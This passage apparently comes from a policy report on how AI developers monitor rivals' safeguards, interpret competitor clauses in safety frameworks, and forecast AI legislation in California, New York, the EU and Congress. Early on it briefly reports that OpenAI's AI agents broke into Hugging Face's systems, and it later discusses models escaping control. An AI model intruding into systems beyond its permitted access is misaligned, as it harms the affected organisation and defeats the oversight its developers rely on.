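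One reason to track competitors is that a safeguard reduces total risk less once attackers can get the same help from a rival's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if careful developers pause to build protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will lead the field.

Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring increases computing use by about 20%. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power.

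### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' existing models. These figures come from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

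OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit clause. It ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. If another developer produces a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports that claim.

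Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording is looser. The company argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and says it may lower its security levels for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. An earlier version said more directly that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

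Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the current text, these commitments set conditions under which Anthropic must do more, rather than conditions for loosening its safeguards.

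| Clause | What the developer has to establish | What it then may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May reduce its own safeguards, subject to the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind, security levels | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | May lower the security of its own model |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
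| Anthropic, careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

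OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm the rival's weakness before it reduces any safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Poor monitoring would weaken Anthropic's first two commitments, however, because they oblige it to delay only if the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

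The first commitment requires strong evidence. Suppose five rivals could plausibly build a highly capable model within six months, and their chances are independent. For Anthropic to be 95% sure that none of them will, each rival's chance has to be about 1% or less. If each had a 10% chance, Anthropic could be only 59% sure of its lead, which is too low to count as clear evidence.

Neither of the first two commitments applies if Anthropic isn't ahead and a single competitor with a highly capable model is careless. Anthropic still expects to maintain its own planned protections whatever others do. But if it decides to proceed partly because rivals already pose similar risks, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to push for regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and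 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

### Which clauses are in force

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be current in December. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August but doesn't seem to have produced a new one yet. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still judged the company's new model by the existing framework. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework for documenting the safety of large training runs was a work in progress. The April 2025 clause therefore seems to stand, although OpenAI could drop or change it in the rewrite.

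Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its clause. OpenAI promised to announce any such use, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used the clause. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

Anthropic has since slowed down on its own initiative. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Version 3.4 explicitly allows such steps outside the competitor scenarios, so the pause doesn't show that Anthropic thinks one of those scenarios applies.

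One recent finding comes close to the trigger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research.

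The second condition requires progress to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. Version 3.4 specifies that exceeding the pace Anthropic would have managed without AI isn't enough. If other things are slowing progress, AI could double what researchers achieve without speeding up progress overall. METR's finding may be a comparison with what would have happened without AI, in which case it wouldn't meet the threshold. Two rivals reading the same headline could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's commitments had come into effect.

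Critics objected to both companies' changes. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company introduced it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. But it warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

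### The three-step test

Williams and colleagues break the case for lowering safeguards into three steps. The developer has to show that a rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them would leave total risk roughly unchanged. The developers don't explain in their frameworks how they would show any of this.

At the first step, a developer is likely to overestimate its rival. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate their models' abilities, and their published tests may not be comparable. Even a developer with full access to its own model can struggle to judge whether it has reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. An outsider who inferred from those protections that Opus 4 had passed the threshold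 would have concluded more than Anthropic's own evidence supported. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

At the second step, a developer is likely to underestimate the rival's safeguards, because many of them are invisible from outside. The rival may keep its monitoring secret so that attackers can't plan around it, or get the same protection from a different technique from the developer's. Bias makes this worse. A team knows how much work went into its own safeguards, and if it is under pressure to release a model, it has a reason to think poorly of a competitor's.

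If a developer gets each of the test's three steps right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 51% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a company that wants to relax its safeguards may err in its own favor at every step.

The third step would be difficult even with perfect information about the rival. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and a little-known company offers a model that will assist any of them. Seventy find it and switch. The other 30 stay with a well-known developer's model, whose filters stop 90% of them, so 73 people get help in total. If the well-known developer removes its filters because an unfiltered alternative exists, all 100 get help, an increase of 37%.

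The developers' argument is much stronger if nearly every attacker would switch. If 98 of the 100 attackers would switch to the unprotected model, the famous developer's filters stop fewer than two of them. The money spent on filters might then do more good elsewhere, such as helping software maintainers fix flaws. The developer therefore needs to estimate the share of attackers who would switch. Some won't because they don't know the other model exists or find it too hard to run, especially if it is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware.

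A second model can also add risk in ways unrelated to switching. Two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds victims whatever the first one does. A second unsafe model also makes loss of control more likely. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

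Even correct decisions can add up to a dangerous result. If ten decisions in a row each raise total risk by 5%, and each company judges its own increase too small to matter, together they raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival prevents it from becoming less protective than the weakest company, but competitors can still keep weakening their safeguards towards that company's level.

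A fixed baseline would catch this slow increase. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons already uses one, comparing a model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that wanted to lower a safeguard could report the added risk relative to both rivals' current models and those available in a fixed year. The risk added by each decision might look negligible on the first measure, but the second would show how much risk had grown across the industry since that year.

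### What public sources reveal

Different public sources inform different steps of the test. Most provide some evidence about capability but very little about safeguards, which are harder to observe and usually matter more to the decision.

Monitoring naturally starts with system cards, the reports on test results and known risks that developers publish with new models. Sometimes a company itself discloses that its model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such an admission brings extra safeguards and scrutiny, so a company has little to gain by making it falsely. It therefore deserves less doubt than a claim that a model falls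 below a threshold.

Anthropic's Risk Reports can reveal unreleased models to competitors well before a product launch. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. This applies to risks from automated research or from the model acting against its developer's intentions. However, the public versions can contain redactions, and the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has made that determination.

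A developer can also test a rival's released model as an ordinary customer. This provides the best public evidence of capability because the developer can use its own private tests, but it has to follow the rival's terms of service. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025 for allegedly breaking its terms, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

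Developers learn less about safeguards from direct testing. Suppose a developer sends 300 harmful requests to a rival's model and the filters block every one. The failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a filter that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300. An attacker who sent another 300 requests to such a filter would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

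The tester may also miss some layers of protection. Anthropic's 2024 plans for its stronger safeguards had four layers: checks on who gets access, filters that act immediately, slower monitoring of past conversations, and rapid repair when someone gets past the others. A tester sees the filters at once. The slower monitoring may lead to a ban a week later, after the test has finished, and the repairs show up only if the tester tries the same attack again. To compare two companies fairly, a developer should run identical attacks on both services, repeat the successful ones a few weeks later, and record any bans.

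Developers sometimes test unreleased models in public, under code names, on leaderboards where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In late April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on one such leaderboard, and similar models followed. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that one of these models had been a version of it. A rival that recognised the model would have had about two weeks' notice, enough to adjust an announcement but far too little to prepare a new safeguard. Rivals can also learn almost nothing about safeguards from anonymous models, because the filters on the finished product may be quite different.

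Data centres give much longer notice. Analysts such as Epoch AI use satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate how much power a site can use, and from that the number of chips it can run. Take an invented site with 300 megawatts. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site can run roughly 210,000 of them. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. At 40% of full speed for 90 days, the total is:

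210,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations

This is close to the most compute the site could use for one training run of that length. If half the chips are serving customers and training lasts 45 days, the figure falls to a quarter. The estimate can therefore rule out a very large training run at a small site, but it can't show that a large site is hosting one. It also doesn't account for better training methods, which let a rival get more from the same chips.

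Hiring is weaker evidence. An advertisement for staff to test biological risks may mean that a company expects a dangerous model, or that it is only now filling a gap that other developers closed long ago. It also shows only the company's plans for safety, which it may not have carried out. The most useful detail is often a named product or a start date. A developer tracking competitors should get this from the advertisement and should not ask new employees to reveal a former employer's secrets.

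Company filings offer more reliable figures because misleading investors can lead to legal penalties. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. A company that lists in the United States has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a description of its main risks, followed by quarterly and annual reports. Rivals can use these documents to follow the company's spending on research and its commitments to buy computing power. Lawyers tend to include almost anything that could go wrong in the section on risks, so a warning about dangerous models isn't evidence that the company has one. A warning that is new or much more specific than last year's is still worth investigating.

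Executives also disclose plans voluntarily. On 30 November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the delay to the company's next training run would last at least six weeks, and longer if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by January. Rivals therefore learned the earliest date training would start. They couldn't have estimated this nearly as precisely from chips or job advertisements, but their only evidence for it is Anthropic's own statement.

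### Testing with a rival's consent

A company can learn more if its rival cooperates. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

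The exercise produced the kind of comparison the second step requires. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons, but o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on many of its tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. The results are more believable because neither company found its own models better on every measure.

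The results of OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models would still not have been enough to justify lowering a safeguard. Relaxing the outer filters let each company see how the other's model behaved, but not how well the whole service protected the public. Each company also designed its tests around its own models, so a strange result could come from an unfamiliar interface. The results were also soon out of date, because by the time they were published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

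Independent evaluators could make such access routine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, the first of which is for companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. If the same evaluator worked inside several companies, it could tell each one whether another had passed a threshold and whether its safeguards were comparable, without revealing test results or trade secrets. This would help with the first two steps of GovAI's test, but the third would still require evidence about attackers and users.

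### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first circulated in 2013, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind everything so far, that a developer makes safer decisions when it knows more about its rivals.

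In the model, chance gives each team a level of capability. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the system, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A team that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team dislikes a rival's safe success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

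The effect of information is easiest to see with two such teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 2 with equal likelihood. Working out the choices from which neither team would want to depart gives these results:

| What the teams know | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's capability | Full safety | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half their own capability | About 33% |
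| Both capabilities | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1 | About 42% |

A team that knows nothing gains little by taking risks. If it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other team stays at 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. But it now has a 10% chance of disaster if it wins, so its chance of a safe win falls from 50% to 49.4%.

When both teams know both capabilities, the leader can calculate how careful it can be and still win. A leader 0.2 ahead has to cut its safety to 0.2, because the other team could overtake it by taking more risk. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader more than 1 ahead can choose full safety and still win, but leads this large occur in only a quarter of cases, too few to offset the danger of the close races.

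Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They model states competing over a dangerous military technology, in which better performance raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Under that assumption, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close take more risks. The danger is usually greater when small advantages in performance produce large differences in the chance of winning.

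Both models assume a single race with one decisive winner, while real developers release new AI models every few months and share the market. In the first model, the chance of disaster also depends only on the winner's safety, whereas a real attacker can use an AI model from the developer in third place. The assumption of a decisive winner would fit better if AI systems began to develop their own successors, since a small lead could then grow quickly. Anthropic's first two commitments cover that situation.

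The commitment for a developer in the lead follows the model's logic quite closely. Anthropic promises to be careful while it has a significant lead, and is no longer bound by that promise once the lead disappears. If the lead is six months and the safety work takes eight, Anthropic could delay for most of those six months and then proceed with the work unfinished. With better information about rivals, Anthropic would learn sooner that it had time for the delay, or that it didn't.

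Amodei also thinks that leading helps Anthropic start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices because these attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead accelerates the field too. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead makes others race too, and that the safety standard they are racing towards is still far too low. The two disagree mostly about how much rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices compared with its speed. A developer could investigate this by recording how long competitors take to adopt a new safeguard and to match a new capability.

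The race models cover what developers know about one another's capabilities, but not what happens when they can check one another's safeguards. Checking safeguards might have the opposite effect. A company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same, and credible evidence that they aren't would remove that reason. Anthropic's second commitment requires it to match competitors that can demonstrate strong safety, which gives those competitors some reason to let Anthropic see their work.

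A developer can therefore be more open about its protections than about its progress. It could publish the attacks its filters withstand and let an evaluator confirm that a model is above or below a threshold, while keeping exact scores and training dates private. Rivals will still learn something about its progress, because a company that suddenly announces much stronger safeguards has probably built a model that needs them.

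## Anticipating regulation

Legislatures publish their drafts, votes and deadlines, so a developer has much more information about a coming law than about a rival's next model. But most bills fail, and those that pass often change so much that preparing for the original text wastes effort.

### From concern to enforceable duty

A legal duty often starts with an incident or an expert report. Officials consult, somebody drafts a bill, legislators vote on it, and a governor or president signs it. A regulator then explains how it will apply the law and eventually gains the power to punish companies that ignore it.

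| Stage | What to watch | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or report | Official inquiries and government-appointed expert groups | Whether anyone will draft a law |
| Consultation | Calls for evidence and open letters | Which demands the drafters will accept |
| Draft | The text, its sponsors and its amendments | Whether it will reach a vote |
| Vote | Committee and floor votes | Whether the executive will sign |
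| Signature | Signing or veto messages, promises to amend | The final details |
| Guidance | Draft rules and codes of practice | How strict the regulator will be |
| Enforcement | Information requests and first fines | How courts will read the law |

As with other indicators, the earlier stages of legislation give weaker evidence. The notice a developer gets also depends on when the law takes effect. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while New York's RAISE Act allows just over a year. A developer that always waited for a signature would have had very little time to prepare for the California law.

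### Tracking and classifying bills

Of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress from 2001 to 2015, only 2,513 (about 3.6%) became law, according to *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016). Bills that clear a committee are more likely to become law, but they often advance no further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

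Software can help sort through this many bills. Nay trained a model to estimate each bill's chance of enactment from its text and its context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Context predicted enactment better than text when a bill was new, but text was the better predictor when the model used the bill's latest version. Combining the two always worked best. A developer using such a tool should therefore rerun it after every amendment.

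Accuracy figures for tools that predict whether bills will pass can be misleading, because a program that predicted failure for every bill in Congress would be right 96% of the time. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports a more useful measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most cases with few false alarms. Its classifier scored 0.86 on bills that failed but only 0.41 on bills that passed. Such a tool can screen out bills that are likely to fail, but it can't reliably identify the few that will pass.

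*Which bills are lobbied?* (Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma, 2020) used text classifiers to detect whether anyone had lobbied on a US bill, with 78% accuracy, and 88% for heavily lobbied bills. Such classifiers could help a developer find obscure bills that matter to its industry, although heavy lobbying doesn't mean that a bill will pass. Today's language models read legal text far better than these older classifiers, but the hardest part of forecasting whether a bill will pass is political. A developer should therefore test any new tool on past AI bills before relying on it.

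### California: from a veto to SB 53

Developers who tracked only the votes on California's SB 1047 would have wrongly expected it to become law. The bill would have required companies building very large models to guard against catastrophic harm. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, softened it in August, and the Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, according to Bustamante. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, calls an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry.

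Newsom's veto was also a good early warning of the next law. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wanted rules based on evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was already working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on an analysis of frontier models. Wiener said he would engage with the governor's group the following year.

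By the end of September 2024, a developer could therefore have known that a second attempt was likely, who would supply the evidence, and what the governor disliked about the first attempt, but not the text of the new bill. The experts published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 in July. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so developers had 15 months' notice from the veto and about six months' notice from the July text.

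A developer can often predict what a law will contain by looking at what careful companies already do, especially if the government has asked experts to base the law on evidence. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who disclose serious risks. Much of this was already industry practice. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of twelve companies' voluntary policies.

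### New York: two versions of one law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In October, the bill-tracking firm MultiState (2025) recalled its earlier prediction that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would make it politically easier for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign RAISE. It added that the amendments Hochul could request might bring the two laws closer together. Both predictions were correct. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

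Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the December text covered developers based on their spending on computing, while the agreed version used a revenue threshold of $500 million. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law takes effect. A compliance team that started from the December text would have had to redo some of its work.

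SB 53 was a better guide to New York's RAISE Act. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final New York law copies California's thresholds for revenue and computing power and much of its language about safety frameworks. But developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Large, privately held developers must also tell New York who owns 5% or more of the company. A developer that used SB 53 to predict RAISE would have been right about most of the law, but its incident process would have been too slow for New York's deadline.

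Summaries of the amendments differ even on the starting date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, while Wiley and other law firms give 1 January 2027. A developer should take its deadlines from the final text once it exists.

Both laws also include a schedule for revision. California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year. From January 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report on safety incidents and may suggest changes to the law. The office can also write additional rules, so developers need to keep monitoring regulation after the law is signed.

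### How experts and prediction markets performed

Like MultiState, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* assessed the politics correctly. Before Newsom signed SB 53, it considered the bill more likely to become law than SB 1047 because SB 53 only required transparency and followed the advice of the governor's own experts. Neither source gave a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts. A developer consulting experts should ask each of them privately for a probability at each stage of a bill and keep the answers.

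Prediction markets produce numerical forecasts. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions such as whether a bill will become law. The table compares three of Manifold's forecasts with the outcomes, using the Brier score (lower is better).

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance of becoming law | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 9 days before the decision | 23% | Vetoed | 0.05 |
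| Any California AI safety law in 2025 | 16 days before the decision | 52% | Signed | 0.23 |
| RAISE Act | 3 days before the decision | 43% | Signed | 0.32 |

The average is 0.20, slightly better than guessing 50% each time. Three forecasts can't establish how accurate such markets are, but they show that a market can be nearly uninformative days before a signature. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 51% in January 2025, when ten people had traded. By mid-September, around the time the legislature passed SB 53, only three more people had joined and the market was at 52%.

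Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* did much better. In the forum thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant questioned the market's estimate because the base rate of vetoes was only about 15%. The traders were right to depart from that base rate, and by 20 September they put a veto at 77%. SB 1047 also attracted far more interest. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* records 519 traders and $554,000 in volume on a separate real-money market.

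Most AI bills attract much less money on prediction markets. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Prediction Markets A New Frontier* estimates that the two largest American platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled $44 billion in contracts in 2025, but sport made up most of Kalshi's volume and about half of Polymarket's. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that in May 2026, a Polymarket question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027 stood at 23%. Its total volume was $151.51, so one person could have moved the price with a small bet.

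A question's wording can matter as much as the number of traders. New York rewrote RAISE so heavily that the creator of Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* asked two AI models whether it was still the same bill, and both answered yes. A June 2025 market gave a Texas AI bill, HB 1709, a 3% chance of becoming law. That bill failed, but the governor signed a narrower one, HB 149, the same month. A developer should ask about both particular bills and the duty it would face, such as publishing a safety framework.

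### Europe: a denial followed by a delay

The EU's AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause of certain duties on high-risk and general-purpose AI, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. The next day, a European Commission spokesman replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay.

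The spokesman's reason was that the law already contained deadlines, which was true, but legislators can change a deadline by passing another law. A second denial, in September, was more carefully worded. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) quotes an official ruling out "an overall moratorium", which left room for a partial one. A monitor should compare the exact wording of successive denials, because a narrower denial can mean that officials are considering an exception.

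The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline for high-risk duties, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. But as ComplexDiscovery pointed out, the date on which the EU's AI Office gained full power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models remained 2 August 2026. A frontier developer that read only headlines about a delay could have missed a deadline that still applied to it.

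A delay was possible from July 2025 and probable from November. But the old date stayed in force until late July 2026, so companies had to be ready for either date. A sensible plan in those months was to do the work both dates required and put off spending that only the earlier date required.

### Washington in December 2026

Federal law is harder to forecast because the politics have just changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so anyone tracking bills by stage will see them all go back to the start, even though support for regulation has probably grown.

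*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

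The main obstacles are the last stages, the Senate vote and a possible presidential veto. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. New Republican sponsors would therefore be more informative than another Democratic bill. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, hasn't formally joined the new version.

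Different parts of the same bill can also give developers different amounts of notice. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, a developer would have until about the end of 2028 to prepare for most duties but would need to be ready for an emergency order straight away.

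Governments can also put pressure on developers without passing a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The instruction follows a voluntary accord that the largest companies signed in September, but few would want to miss a deadline set by the president's task force.

### When to start preparing

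Imagine a bill that requires developers to keep detailed records of every large training run. A developer's policy team gives it a 50% chance of clearing committee, a 60% chance of passing both chambers if it does, and a 70% chance of a signature if it passes:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

No single stage looks like a serious barrier, yet the bill has only a 21% chance of becoming law. Suppose that building the record system now costs $1 million, but building it in a hurry after the signature costs $8 million. By the cost rule described earlier, the developer should start now if the chance of enactment is above one in eight, or 12.5%. It could also start somewhere in between:

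| Start work | Chance that the work is needed by then | Cost if it goes ahead | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Not yet known | $1 million | $1 million |
| After committee | 50% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| After both chambers | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| After signature | 21% | $8 million | $1.68 million |

Starting now is cheapest. But if starting after the committee vote cost only $1.5 million, the average cost of waiting would fall to $750,000, and the developer should wait.

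Similar bills elsewhere strengthen the case for starting early. If three states were considering this duty, each with an independent 21% chance of adopting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 51%. The states aren't independent, as SB 53 and RAISE show. If one state's law encourages others to follow and each state's overall chance is still 21%, the chance that at least one adopts the duty is lower than 51%, but the chance of having to comply in several states is higher.

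### Forecasting a law while trying to change it

The developer in this example might also lobby against the bill. If its lobbyists think they can cut the chance of a signature from 70% to 40%, the estimated chance of enactment falls to 12%, just below the threshold, and the developer would decide not to prepare. That decision depends entirely on the lobbyists' opinion of their own influence, which they have reason to overrate. It is safer to make two forecasts, one with the planned lobbying and one without, and to have someone outside the lobbying team estimate the difference.

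Lobbying can also change a law without stopping it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists negotiated changes that made RAISE more like SB 53, although the sponsors won stronger incident reporting in the final version. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. New York's final law similarly lets its new office accept compliance with designated federal rules for some reporting duties, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI's request had any effect.

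Supporting a bill also complicates a developer's forecast of whether it will become law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. An outside forecaster could reasonably treat the endorsement as a sign that industry opposition was weakening. Anthropic's own forecasters already knew the company's position, so the endorsement could change their forecast only through its effect on other people.

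Anthropic has since tried to shape federal law more directly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company gave members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models and accept regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei then published five principles for legislation in November, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development.

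The SAFE draft includes embedded evaluators and limits on the growth of capabilities, so it overlaps with at least two of these principles. Its sponsors released an outline in the same month as Amodei's essay, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom, and both may have drawn on ideas already circulating. Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted, since Anthropic's own draft would override some state laws, while none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. If SAFE passes, Anthropic shouldn't count that as an ordinary forecasting success, because it campaigned for some of what the bill contains.

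### Gathering information about critics

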